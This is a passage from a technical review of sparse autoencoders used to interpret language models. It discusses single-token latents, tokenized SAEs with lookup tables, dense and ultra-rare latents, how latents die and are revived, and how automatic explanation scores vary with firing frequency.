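Frequency may not be the only reason SAEs favour tokens. A word has a similar direction each time it occurs, while a behaviour such as reasoning can take many forms. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show how a sparsity penalty can preserve the word but remove most of the behaviour. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", with strength 1, plus a variable part with a length of about 1 that spreads randomly over 100 directions. Each of those directions has a strength of only about 0.1. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.5, the lowest-loss solution shrinks every strength by 0.25, or to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75, but less than 2% of the variable part's squared length remains. This happens even if the SAE has a latent for every direction.

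Ma and colleagues also tested latents that fired more strongly on reasoning than on other text. They took a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent and inserted them into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45–90% of the latents. They had chosen the latents by each one's highest activation in a passage, which may favour latents that respond to single words.

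### Counting the token latents

Dooms and Wilhelm's estimates come from RES-JB, a public collection of SAEs for GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents per layer. They classified latents by running isolated tokens through the model and using the results to predict which tokens would activate each latent. In layer 8, 76% of latents fired on at least one isolated token. For 39% of these, the prediction matched the latent's top token, and for 66% it matched at least one of its tokens. These matches amount to about 30% and 50% of all latents, respectively, so the 35–45% estimate falls between them.

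A latent that fires on an isolated token can still have a broader meaning. For example, a latent for numbers could fire on "seven". So Dooms and Wilhelm also inspected the first 21 latents in layer 8 by hand. Nine responded to one token, such as "told", "recipe" or "With", and four responded to a small set, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Most of the others responded to pairs, such as the "s" in "20s", or depended on earlier text. The estimates for single tokens and pairs overlap, because a latent for "told" also helps reconstruct "told me".

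Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, report a figure of only 1.48% for the same SAEs. They examined the 20 strongest activations of each latent and set three conditions:

- at least 60% of the activations are on the same word
- the token is a complete word, not a fragment
- the second-strongest activation is at least 30% weaker than the strongest

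The third condition can exclude even a perfect detector, such as a latent that fires at 10 on one "told" and at 9.8 on the next. Dropping the second condition raises the count from 364 latents to 4,227.

The percentage is also easy to misread because Cho and colleagues counted latents across all 12 layers but divided by the number in one layer. Layer 0 contains 331 of the 364 latents they counted, which is 1.35% of the latents in that layer. Only one latent in layer 8 meets their conditions, although Dooms and Wilhelm found nine single-token latents among the first 21 in that layer. The strict definition therefore probably misses most single-token latents there, while a count based on isolated tokens may include some latents with broader meanings.

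Larger dictionaries tend to have more latents for individual tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm counted how many different tokens strongly activated each latent in SAEs of several sizes for GPT-2 small. The smallest SAEs had no room for latents specific to one token or a few. Medium-sized SAEs had many latents that covered several tokens, and the largest had more that covered specific tokens. By Cho and colleagues' strict definition, the share of single-token latents rose from 0.8% to 1.48% as the dictionary grew eightfold.

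The share of a dictionary used for individual tokens can't keep rising if each token gets only one latent. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so latents for all of them would take up 0.5% of a dictionary with 10 million alive latents. Latents for pairs of tokens, or for the same token in different contexts, could take up far more.

### Token frequency and reconstruction error

RES-JB SAEs reconstruct common tokens more accurately than rare ones. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the error on each isolated token with the token's count in OpenWebText. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the error fell as the count rose, and fewer latents fired on common tokens. They think the most common tokens have their own latents, while rarer tokens share latents with others of similar meaning. The trend was weaker for the 92,000 most common token pairs, possibly because these consist of tokens that are common individually.

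This evidence is a correlation across tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm did not control for other differences between common and rare tokens. For example, longer activation vectors tend to produce larger squared errors. The test also used isolated tokens, so it doesn't show how errors vary with frequency in running text.

Cho and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks zone" of medium frequency, which looks like a different pattern. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, 66.5% of the single-token latents were for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and only 5.7% were for the 1,000 most common. But the middle band contains nine times as many tokens as the top 1,000. If every latent represents a different token, about 1 in 41 tokens in the middle band has a latent, compared with 1 in 53 of the most common and 1 in 440 beyond rank 10,000, so rare tokens are by far the least likely to have one.

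### Moving tokens into a table

Dooms and Wilhelm's tokenized SAE adds one term to the reconstruction:

x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M + W_lookup(t)

W_lookup is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and t is the current token. The encoder stays the same, so computing the latents doesn't require the table.

Each vector in the table starts at half the activation that its token produces alone. Training then adjusts the table and the latents together. A vector in the table changes only when its token occurs, so the table has a learning rate up to 100 times that of the rest of the SAE. This rate does not vary with token frequency, so the vectors for rare tokens may stay close to their starting values.

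A small example shows how the table can free a latent. Suppose the words "bank" and "told" are equally common, and half of each word's occurrences are in financial text. The activations have three entries, for "bank", "told" and finance:

| Word and context | Activation | Vector from the table | Left for the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", financial text | (3, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
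| "bank", other text | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| "told", financial text | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| "told", other text | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

An ordinary SAE with two latents, one for each word, and no biases has a squared error of 1 in financial text and 0 elsewhere, an average of 0.5. Replacing the "told" latent with one for finance would leave an error of 9 on every "told", an average of 4.5, so the SAE keeps its word latents. With the table, a single finance latent makes every reconstruction exact, and the other latent can represent something else.

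### How much the table helps

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. In layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final error 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded to any single token.

Both types of SAE in the comparison had 12,288 latents, but the table adds about 50,000 vectors, which L0 doesn't count. Counting the table's vector as one more active latent would hardly change the 25% figure, but the extra capacity may explain part of the gain. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary SAE with a larger dictionary and about as many parameters as the SAE with the table.

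Dooms and Wilhelm also trained TopK SAEs on the larger model Pythia-1.4B. They measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation:

| Layer | Ordinary TopK | Tokenized TopK | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The tokenized SAEs' table helped in every layer, though proportionally less in later ones. The SAEs trained on only 70 million tokens, too few to finish learning. Short training probably favours the tokenized SAEs because their table starts with useful vectors, but Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign of the ordinary SAEs catching up.

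To find out whether the latents had become more interesting, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE each came from. On a complexity scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU SAEs. But RES-JB, which has no table, scored 2.5. With only 20 latents per SAE, the gap between 2.5 and 3.0 could easily be due to chance, and they call the results preliminary.

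Dooms and Wilhelm also found an increase in complexity using an automatic test. For each latent, they took the text that activated it most and measured how many of the final tokens the latent needed to fire. More latents in the tokenized SAEs needed at least three. But in their list of about 25 latents from one tokenized SAE, only one responded to an overall theme, film storylines. Most responded to parts of words, pairs of words, or words near punctuation. The allocation model predicts this, since common pairs are the next most frequent patterns once single tokens are in the table. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences, but they did not test whether the freed latents represented rarer concepts.

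### Is token identity really clutter?

A language model needs information about the current token to predict the next one, so token latents can be useful even though Dooms and Wilhelm call them "uninteresting". The base64 latent for digits described earlier, for example, lowers the probability that the next token is another digit.

Cho and colleagues tested how much such latents matter by subtracting each one's contribution from the activation wherever it fired. They measured the change in the model's logit for the latent's token, the score that determines the token's probability. In 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer with one type of SAE, removing these latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing other latents of similar strength. The tests covered models with up to 9 billion parameters.

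These tests used latents whose decoder directions resembled a token's input vector, and this selection could partly build in the result. The effect remained significant in eight of nine checks against other latents with similar alignment. However, the logit shows how likely the model is to repeat the token, not how it uses the token to choose another word. The effect of a removal also depended on the SAE. In Llama Scope SAEs, the token's rank in a prediction read directly from the same layer stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of latents, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2.

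A lookup table keeps token information but makes it harder to interpret, because each token has one fixed vector that combines everything the token implies on average. If "Einstein" is a single token, its vector could include physics and Germany, and the latents for those concepts might then not fire on the name, much as in feature absorption. A property that the token fully determines, such as its first letter, might need no latent.

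This would also affect measurements of which concepts an SAE recovers. An ordinary SAE with a latent for "gold" would pass a test like the one on Sonnet, but a tokenized SAE could fail it while reconstructing "gold" more accurately, because the information would be in the table.

### Separating context without a table

Later designs keep token information in the latents but try to separate it from context. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve 20% of the latents for information that changes slowly. These latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Another loss term encourages them to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens and different ones on tokens from other texts. The remaining latents reconstruct the rest.

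On Gemma-2-2B, this SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a BatchTopK SAE. Classifiers trained on its latents were better at identifying the subject of an exam question, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. The separation therefore did little harm to performance, at least in an SAE with about 16,000 latents.

Lubana and colleagues' method, roughly the opposite of a lookup table, removes what context predicts and represents the rest with sparse latents. When they grouped a story's tokens by their representations, the predictable part grouped them by event, while standard SAEs grouped them mainly by word. The method's sparse latents behaved much like those of a standard SAE, so it probably doesn't reduce the number of latents that represent tokens.

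Averaging activations before training is a more direct way to reduce the influence of individual tokens. Suppose a 100-token passage has a topic with strength 1 at every position and a word with strength 3 at one position. In the average, the topic still has strength 1, but the word has only 0.03. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged over whole turns of conversation with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Their SAE reconstructed the averages well, with an error of 0.097 relative to the averages' squared length. On individual tokens its error was 1.8, worse than the 1.0 it would get by always outputting zero.

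Der and colleagues avoided most of this loss with a nested SAE, in which half of the latents learn to reconstruct the average and the whole dictionary learns to reconstruct individual tokens. Its errors were 0.116 for averages and 0.167 for tokens, close to the 0.097 and 0.162 of SAEs trained separately for each task.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, measured how averaging over chunks of text changes the contents of a dictionary. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens of text either one token at a time or averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They sampled 1,000 latents from each SAE and counted a latent as high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a meaning or function that no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Of the sampled latents, 17.2% were high-level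 in the token-level BatchTopK SAE and 34.8% in the chunk-level one.

The other 82.8% of the token-level dictionary includes latents without a clear pattern as well as token latents, since both failed the test. Wang and colleagues did not rank the high-level latents by concept frequency, so the extra ones may represent broad, common topics instead of rare concepts. They seem to depend less on particular words, though. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait" from reasoning text, the chunk-level SAE still detected 66% of the places where the model backtracked, while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

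## Why do some latents fire almost always, almost never or never?

Concept frequency alone doesn't explain why some latents fire very often and others rarely or never. A latent for "the", one of the most common words in English, fires on only a few per cent of tokens, but many SAEs have dense latents, which fire on more than 10%. Many dense latents track signals that exist on every token, such as its position in the sentence. These SAEs also have latents that fire a handful of times in 100 million tokens or never. Training failures produce many of the rarest latents, but a working latent for a very rare concept can look the same in a short test.

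### Do dense latents come from the language model?

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents reflect the activations or only the way SAEs are trained. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They then removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained new SAEs on the result, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, dense latents formed as before. Dense latents also persisted with longer training.

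Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions. Latent values can't be negative, so a signal that can be positive or negative needs two latents. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire together.

The pairs also help to rule out the explanation that dense latents only add a constant. Activations often have an average far from zero, and a latent could fire on every token just to add that average. Sun and colleagues did find some dense latents aligned with the decoder bias. The retraining experiment can't distinguish a constant from a varying signal, because removing a direction removes both. But a constant has only one sign, so an SAE wouldn't need a pair of latents to represent it.

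### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma Scope SAEs into six groups, using an automatic test for each:

| Group | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic within a text | When steering changes the topic of the output, over 75% of changes go the expected way |
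| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the model's prediction is | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies in ten directions that barely affect the output |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent raises or lowers most share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Part of speech predicts firing with a score above 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5 |
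| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

Latents for parts of speech and for position in a sentence or paragraph are mostly in the early layers, and those for topics are in the middle. The last two layers have more dense latents than the middle ones, including many that affect the model's output directly.

The context-binding latents are the most unusual, because their meaning seems to change from text to text. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. To test this, Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one latent or the other. A second language model judged whether the continuation was more like the first latent's earlier passages or the second's.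 For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation towards the expected topic. For the layer 12 pair, the judge was undecided 4% of the time when it saw passages from the same text, and 71% of the time when it saw passages from other texts.

That contrast makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because any continuation will resemble the text it continues more than an unrelated one. The changes of topic within a single text are more convincing. Even so, Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents represent some abstract property that is hard to describe.

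Nullspace latents can affect the model's confidence indirectly. Before predicting a token, Gemma rescales the final activation to a standard length. Suppose the part that determines the prediction has length 3 and a perpendicular part with almost no direct effect has length 4. The total length is 5, so after rescaling, the part that determines the prediction has 0.6 of the standard length. Without the perpendicular part, it would have the full standard length, and the prediction would be more confident. Sun and colleagues found that removing the direction of one pair of nullspace latents made predictions more confident, and that the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. Other nullspace latents had little effect.

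These groups account for less than half of the dense latents, and Sun and colleagues mostly studied one model. They suspect that some of the remaining dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the latents they can describe may not match the model's own features one to one. According to the workshop paper, SAEs trained from different starting weights find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. Sparsity normally helps an SAE find the right directions because few features occur together. If two signals are present on every token, rotating both directions by 45 degrees can leave the number of active latents unchanged, so sparsity doesn't favor the original directions.

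### Why word counts don't predict dense latents

The frequency of "gold" is the share of tokens that mention it. Signals such as a token's position in its sentence or the uncertainty of a prediction are present on every token, so their frequency is 100%, but how often their latents fire depends on the threshold. If a signal is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.4 fires on 30% of tokens, and one with a threshold of 0.8 fires on 10%.

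Even the frequency of a first letter, which is easy to count, is a poor guide to how often a latent fires. One latent in Gemma's last layer fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Far fewer than 16% of English words begin with R, so the latent can't fire only where such a word comes next. Parts of speech are an exception, since one could label and count them.

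Dense latents are a small share of the dictionary but account for much of L0. In the last layer, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense alphabet latents, which made up 20% of all dense latents. That implies about 105 dense latents out of roughly 16,000, or 0.6%. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add more than ten to L0.

### Should training suppress dense latents?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that the usual penalty on the number of active latents does nothing specific to prevent dense ones. It depends only on the average firing frequency. One latent that fires on half of all tokens costs as much as 5,000 latents that each fire on one token in 10,000. Their alternative adds a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency q_i, which can be written as

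λ Σ (q_i + q_i² / q_0),

where q_0 sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With q_0 = 0.1, the penalty on a latent that fires on half of all tokens is six times higher than before, while the penalty on one that fires on a token in 1,000 rises by only 1%.

A penalty on dense latents largely eliminated them in SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. Reconstruction became slightly worse, and interpretability stayed the same or improved when each latent was weighted by how often it fires. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* also uses a penalty aimed at dense latents. Zhengfu He and colleagues aimed to keep dense latents below 2% of the dictionary in their Llama Scope SAEs.

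In a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the DeepMind report that describes the new penalty, a reader objected that dense latents may represent dense features of the model. Splitting these latents into rarer ones could then take the SAE further from the model's features, even if interpretability scores improve. The retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues strengthens this objection. Splitting also uses up dictionary space, since replacing one latent that fires on 30% of tokens takes at least 30 latents if none may fire on more than 1%.

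### The ultra-rare cluster

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found two separate peaks in how often latents fired in many of their SAEs for a one-layer language model. If latents simply followed concept frequency, one would expect a long tail of rare ones instead. In one SAE, the main peak was near one firing in 100,000 tokens and the other near one in 10 million. Almost all the latents they examined around the main peak were interpretable, but almost none around the other peak were. In the SAE they studied most closely, 292 of 4,096 latents fired on fewer than one token in a million, and another 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens.

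Neel Nanda's 2023 replication found a much larger cluster. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction (97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average direction). A second SAE, trained from different starting weights, had a similar cluster with nearly the same shared direction. But the decoder directions looked random. Since these latents detect almost the same thing but add unrelated directions to the reconstruction, they are unlikely to represent hundreds of different rare concepts.

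Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates* proposed that these latents never learned a useful decoder direction, so whenever they fired, training pushed them to fire less. Training can do this by lowering a latent's bias or by changing its encoder weights on language model neurons that are almost always near zero. The SAE subtracts its decoder bias before encoding, so such a neuron provides a nearly constant input. If that input is always about −0.1, an encoder weight of 5 on it lowers the latent's value by 0.5 on every token, just as a lower bias would. Training pushes every failing latent's weights on these neurons in the same way, so their encoder directions end up alike. The shared direction depends on the language model's activations, which explains why it reappears in a second SAE, but it doesn't represent a concept.

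This account fits another of Nanda's experiments. When he prevented the latents from using the shared direction, a new ultra-rare cluster formed around a different one. Bricken and colleagues also found that longer training turned more ultra-rare latents into dead ones. This process gradually slows down because a latent's weights receive a useful update only when it fires. But late in Nanda's training run, the ultra-rare latents began to fire more often, which we would not expect if they were steadily dying.

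### How to tell an artefact from a rare concept

A fixed frequency cut-off can't separate latents for rare concepts from other ultra-rare latents. In the largest Sonnet SAE, fewer than 300 of the 11.7 million alive latents were active on an average token, so the average alive latent fired less than once in 39,000 tokens. At least 74% of them must therefore have fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nanda's cut-off would classify most of that dictionary as ultra-rare, including any latents for rare elements or vegetables.

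Other properties are more informative:

| Check | Latent for a rare concept | Training artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction | Differs from those of unrelated rare latents | Nearly the same as those of other ultra-rare latents |
| Encoder and decoder directions of the same latent | Usually similar | Unrelated |
| Text about the suspected concept | Fires much more often | Stays about as rare |
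| Removing the latent where it fires | Reconstruction gets worse | Little change, or an improvement |

Bricken and colleagues could clearly separate their two groups by combining firing frequency, bias, and the dot product of the encoder and decoder directions. The dot product helps because a latent that detects a feature and then reconstructs it should have similar encoder and decoder directions. This won't identify every latent correctly, since absorption can also make the two directions differ.

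A more direct test is to run the latent on text about the suspected concept. A mineral that appears once in 10 million tokens of web text might appear once in 100 tokens of an article about it. A working latent for that mineral should then fire about 100,000 times as often in the article.

Retraining the SAE can also be misleading. The shared encoder direction that Nanda found reappeared in the second SAE, so a test that compared only encoder directions would have counted these artefacts as reproducible. Paulo and Belrose avoided this by also requiring the decoder directions to match.

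With artificial data, researchers can rule out the possibility that a latent fires rarely because it tracks a rare concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many apparently dead latents in their BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs still fired occasionally when L0 was low. These latents fired far less often than the rarest feature in the data, which occurs about once in 2,000 samples. They conclude that training had settled on a poor solution.

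### How latents die

A latent affects the reconstruction only when it fires, so ordinary training can't adjust its encoder weights while it is inactive. Suppose a latent's value before the ReLU ranges from −0.5 to 0.2 across all the training text. If one training step lowers its bias by 0.3, the value never rises above −0.1. The latent stops firing and no longer receives updates that could make it fire again. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also stop firing while its value is positive, if other latents always have larger values.

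Bricken and colleagues list several settings that make dead latents more common, including a high learning rate, small batches and repetitive training data. A tighter sparsity limit can also increase their number. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), SAEs with 9,216 latents for Gemini text embeddings had 29% dead latents when 64 could be active at once, but 4% when 256 could.

### Reviving dead latents

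Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents at four points during training, a method called resampling. They identified the latents that hadn't fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 activations and picked one of these for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. They set the latent's decoder direction to the direction of that activation, and its encoder direction to a shorter copy, so that at first the latent would fire only weakly on similar inputs.

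This favours whatever the SAE reconstructs badly, which could include missing concepts, but it can only use activations in the sample. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens has about an 8% chance of being in a sample of 819,200 tokens.

Gao and colleagues give dead latents a continuous training signal instead. Their method, called AuxK, treats a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. On each token, it takes the SAE's reconstruction error e = x − x̂ and has the 512 dead latents with the largest values produce an estimate ê of that error. The total loss becomes

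L + α‖e − ê‖²,

where L is the ordinary loss and α is typically 1/32. The dead latents thus learn to represent what the rest of the SAE misses, and training takes only about 10% more computation. Gao and colleagues also start each latent with its encoder and decoder pointing the same way.

With both measures, only 7% of the latents died in their SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. That left about 15 million alive, more than in the largest Sonnet SAE, which had twice as many latents in total. In *Explanations that Transfer*, a similar auxiliary loss cut the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4%. Neither result shows that the revived latents represent rare concepts, since a latent only has to fire to count as alive.

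AuxK can't help every dead latent. Its usual form sets negative values to zero, so a latent whose value is always negative gets no training signal from it. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) changes this so that negative values also produce a signal. In a small artificial test, latents that got no signal from the standard version began to receive one.

### Why death rates differ so much between models

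The activations an SAE is trained on can determine how many of its latents die. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same dictionary size and sparsity on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%. The share also varied within models. In the protein model ESM3, it was over 80% in early layers and under 20% in later ones.

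Layers with many dead latents had outlier dimensions, which are entries of the activation that are large on every input and hardly change. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero, together changing a latent's value by about 1. A latent that starts with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry has a value near 10 and fires on every input, whatever its content, while one that starts with a weight of −0.01 has a value near −10 and never fires.

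Simon and colleagues measure the strength of this effect by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where μ is the average activation and σ contains the standard deviation of each entry. They calculate the share of latents that are dead before training starts as approximately

- Φ(−C/γ) with a ReLU alone
- Φ(t − C/γ) with TopK, when γ is large

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs, and t depends on the share of latents that can be active at once. For an SAE with 8,192 latents, of which 64 can be active, t is about 2.42:

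| γ | Dead at the start with ReLU alone | Dead at the start with TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 99% |

For AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, γ was about 15 and 98% of latents were dead at the start. The formulas are less exact for some other models, but those with higher γ still tended to have more dead latents. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents with permanently negative values and 0.89 for latents that never made the top k.

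Training can revive dead latents, but often too slowly. A latent whose value is always negative recovers only as the SAE's bias learns the average activation. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK couldn't speed up this recovery, though it prevented some other latents from dying.

Setting the bias to the average activation before training largely solved the problem of dead latents. On AlphaFold3, the share of latents dead at the start fell from 98% to under 5%. On ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents then captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an ordinary SAE with 8,192 captured 73. It was not enough for the genome model Evo1, whose activations vary almost entirely along four directions. Most latents couldn't compete with the few aligned with those directions. Rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in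 all directions eliminated these dead latents.

Outlier dimensions probably don't explain the many dead latents in the largest Sonnet SAE. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE without dead latents for every language model they tested. They studied TopK SAEs, and they note that the sparsity penalty in ReLU SAEs like Sonnet's can kill more latents during training.

### Is a silent latent really dead?

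No finite sample can prove that a latent never fires. If it fires on a share q of tokens, independently of one another, the chance that it stays silent for T tokens is (1 − q)^T, or about e^(−qT). The samples that researchers use give very different results:

| Latent fires once in | Silent for 100,000 tokens | Silent for 10 million | Silent for 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 37% | about 0% | about 0% |
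| 1 million | 90% | under 0.01% | about 0% |
| 12 million | 99% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 100 million | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 billion | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

He et al. look for dead latents in a sample of 100,000 tokens, Templeton et al. and Gao et al. use 10 million, and Bricken et al. use 100 million, so their shares of dead latents are not directly comparable. He et al. regard about 10% inactive latents as satisfactory, noting that these include ultra-rare latents as well as failures.

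The problem is most serious for concepts barely frequent enough to get a latent, which for the largest Sonnet SAE means about one mention in 12 million tokens. A latent that fired equally often would have a 43% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens and so being counted as dead. The true chance may be higher, because mentions of a rare concept tend to cluster in a few documents. If each document that mentions the concept does so five times, such documents appear once in 60 million tokens on average, and the chance of seeing none in 10 million is about 85%.

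Some of the 65% of latents that counted as dead in that SAE may therefore have been working latents for rare concepts. Counting them as alive would raise the number of alive latents, N, and lower the estimated threshold of 1/N. But this can't fully explain why the measured threshold was slightly below the estimate, because the smallest SAE had a similar gap and only 2% of its latents counted as dead.

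The definition of a dead latent can also affect what an SAE learns. At any point in training, a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of having been silent for the last 10 million. AuxK would then treat it as dead and train it on the SAE's current errors, which might pull it away from its concept. Resampling replaces a dead latent's directions altogether. Bricken and colleagues used a longer window, so this latent would rarely be replaced, but one that fires once in 100 million tokens would have about a 36% chance of being replaced at each check.

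In a larger sample, fewer of the latents that can fire stay silent, and the latents that fire only once or twice help to estimate how many the sample still missed. Ecologists estimate the number of species missed by a survey in the same way. If 100,000 latents fire exactly once and 50,000 exactly twice, a standard formula gives a minimum of about 100,000²/(2 × 50,000) = 100,000 more latents that can fire but didn't. This doesn't show which silent latents can fire, or whether they represent concepts. To find out, researchers could test the silent latents on specialised text, where concepts that are rare on the web appear often enough to activate them.

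## Are rarely firing latents harder to explain?

Rarely firing latents don't seem harder to explain than others on the usual tests, but these tests are too lenient to settle the question. Researchers have a language model describe each latent, then check how well the description predicts when the latent fires. They seldom break the results down by firing frequency, and the rarest latents often fire too few times to get a score. The usual choice of test passages also hides false alarms, which matter most for rare latents.

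### How automatic explanation works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that several later studies use. They first ran a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they showed a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. A scoring model then saw only the description and some test passages, and had to predict when the latent fires. There are three main ways to set this task:

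| Method | What the scoring model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the latent fires on each token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Decide whether a whole passage activates the latent | Share of correct answers |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are ones that activate the latent | Share of correct answers |

Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per latent for detection and fuzzing, so random guessing scores 0.5. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

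The same latent can score very differently depending on the method. One latent, described as firing on web links that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scoring model could easily tell a marked link from other marked text, but it couldn't predict which parts of a link activate the latent.

### Scores by firing frequency

Paulo and colleagues report scores by activation strength, layer and dictionary size, but not by firing frequency. Dictionary size is a rough substitute, because latents in a larger dictionary fire less often on average if L0 stays about the same. For Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with about 131,000 latents had median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for an SAE with about 16,000.

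*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) provides a second comparison, using SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M. Raising the number of active latents per token from 32 to 64 doubles the average firing frequency. With this change, the fuzzing score fell from 74.6% to 71.8% and the detection score from 70.2% to 67.2%, although the simulation score rose slightly. Both comparisons suggest that rarer latents are a little easier to explain, but they compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show which latents within a dictionary score worst.

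*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) comes closer to a breakdown by frequency. It mainly studies transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one language model component from that component's input. In some of these transcoders, each latent could only be on or off. These scored at least as well as ordinary transcoders when all latents counted equally, but often worse when latents were weighted by how often they fired. The on-off transcoders had more latents that fired extremely often, in one case on over half of all tokens, and these latents tended to score low.

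A few such latents can dominate a weighted average. Suppose 99 latents each fire on one token in 10,000 and score 0.8, and one latent fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.3. The plain average is 0.795 and the weighted average is 0.31. The result is evidence that the most frequent latents are hard to explain, but the rarest latents barely affect it. Part of the difficulty may come from the pipeline. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues identified in SAEs track a token's position in the text, which a 32-token passage doesn't show.

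Many of the rarest latents fire too few times to be scored reliably. In the Gemma SAE with 131,000 latents, about 30% fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% didn't fire. Describing and scoring a latent on separate passages takes 140 passages that activate it, but a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens provides only about 100 in this sample. A latent at the threshold for the largest Sonnet SAE, which fires about once in 12 million tokens, would need a sample of about 1.7 billion tokens to provide 140.

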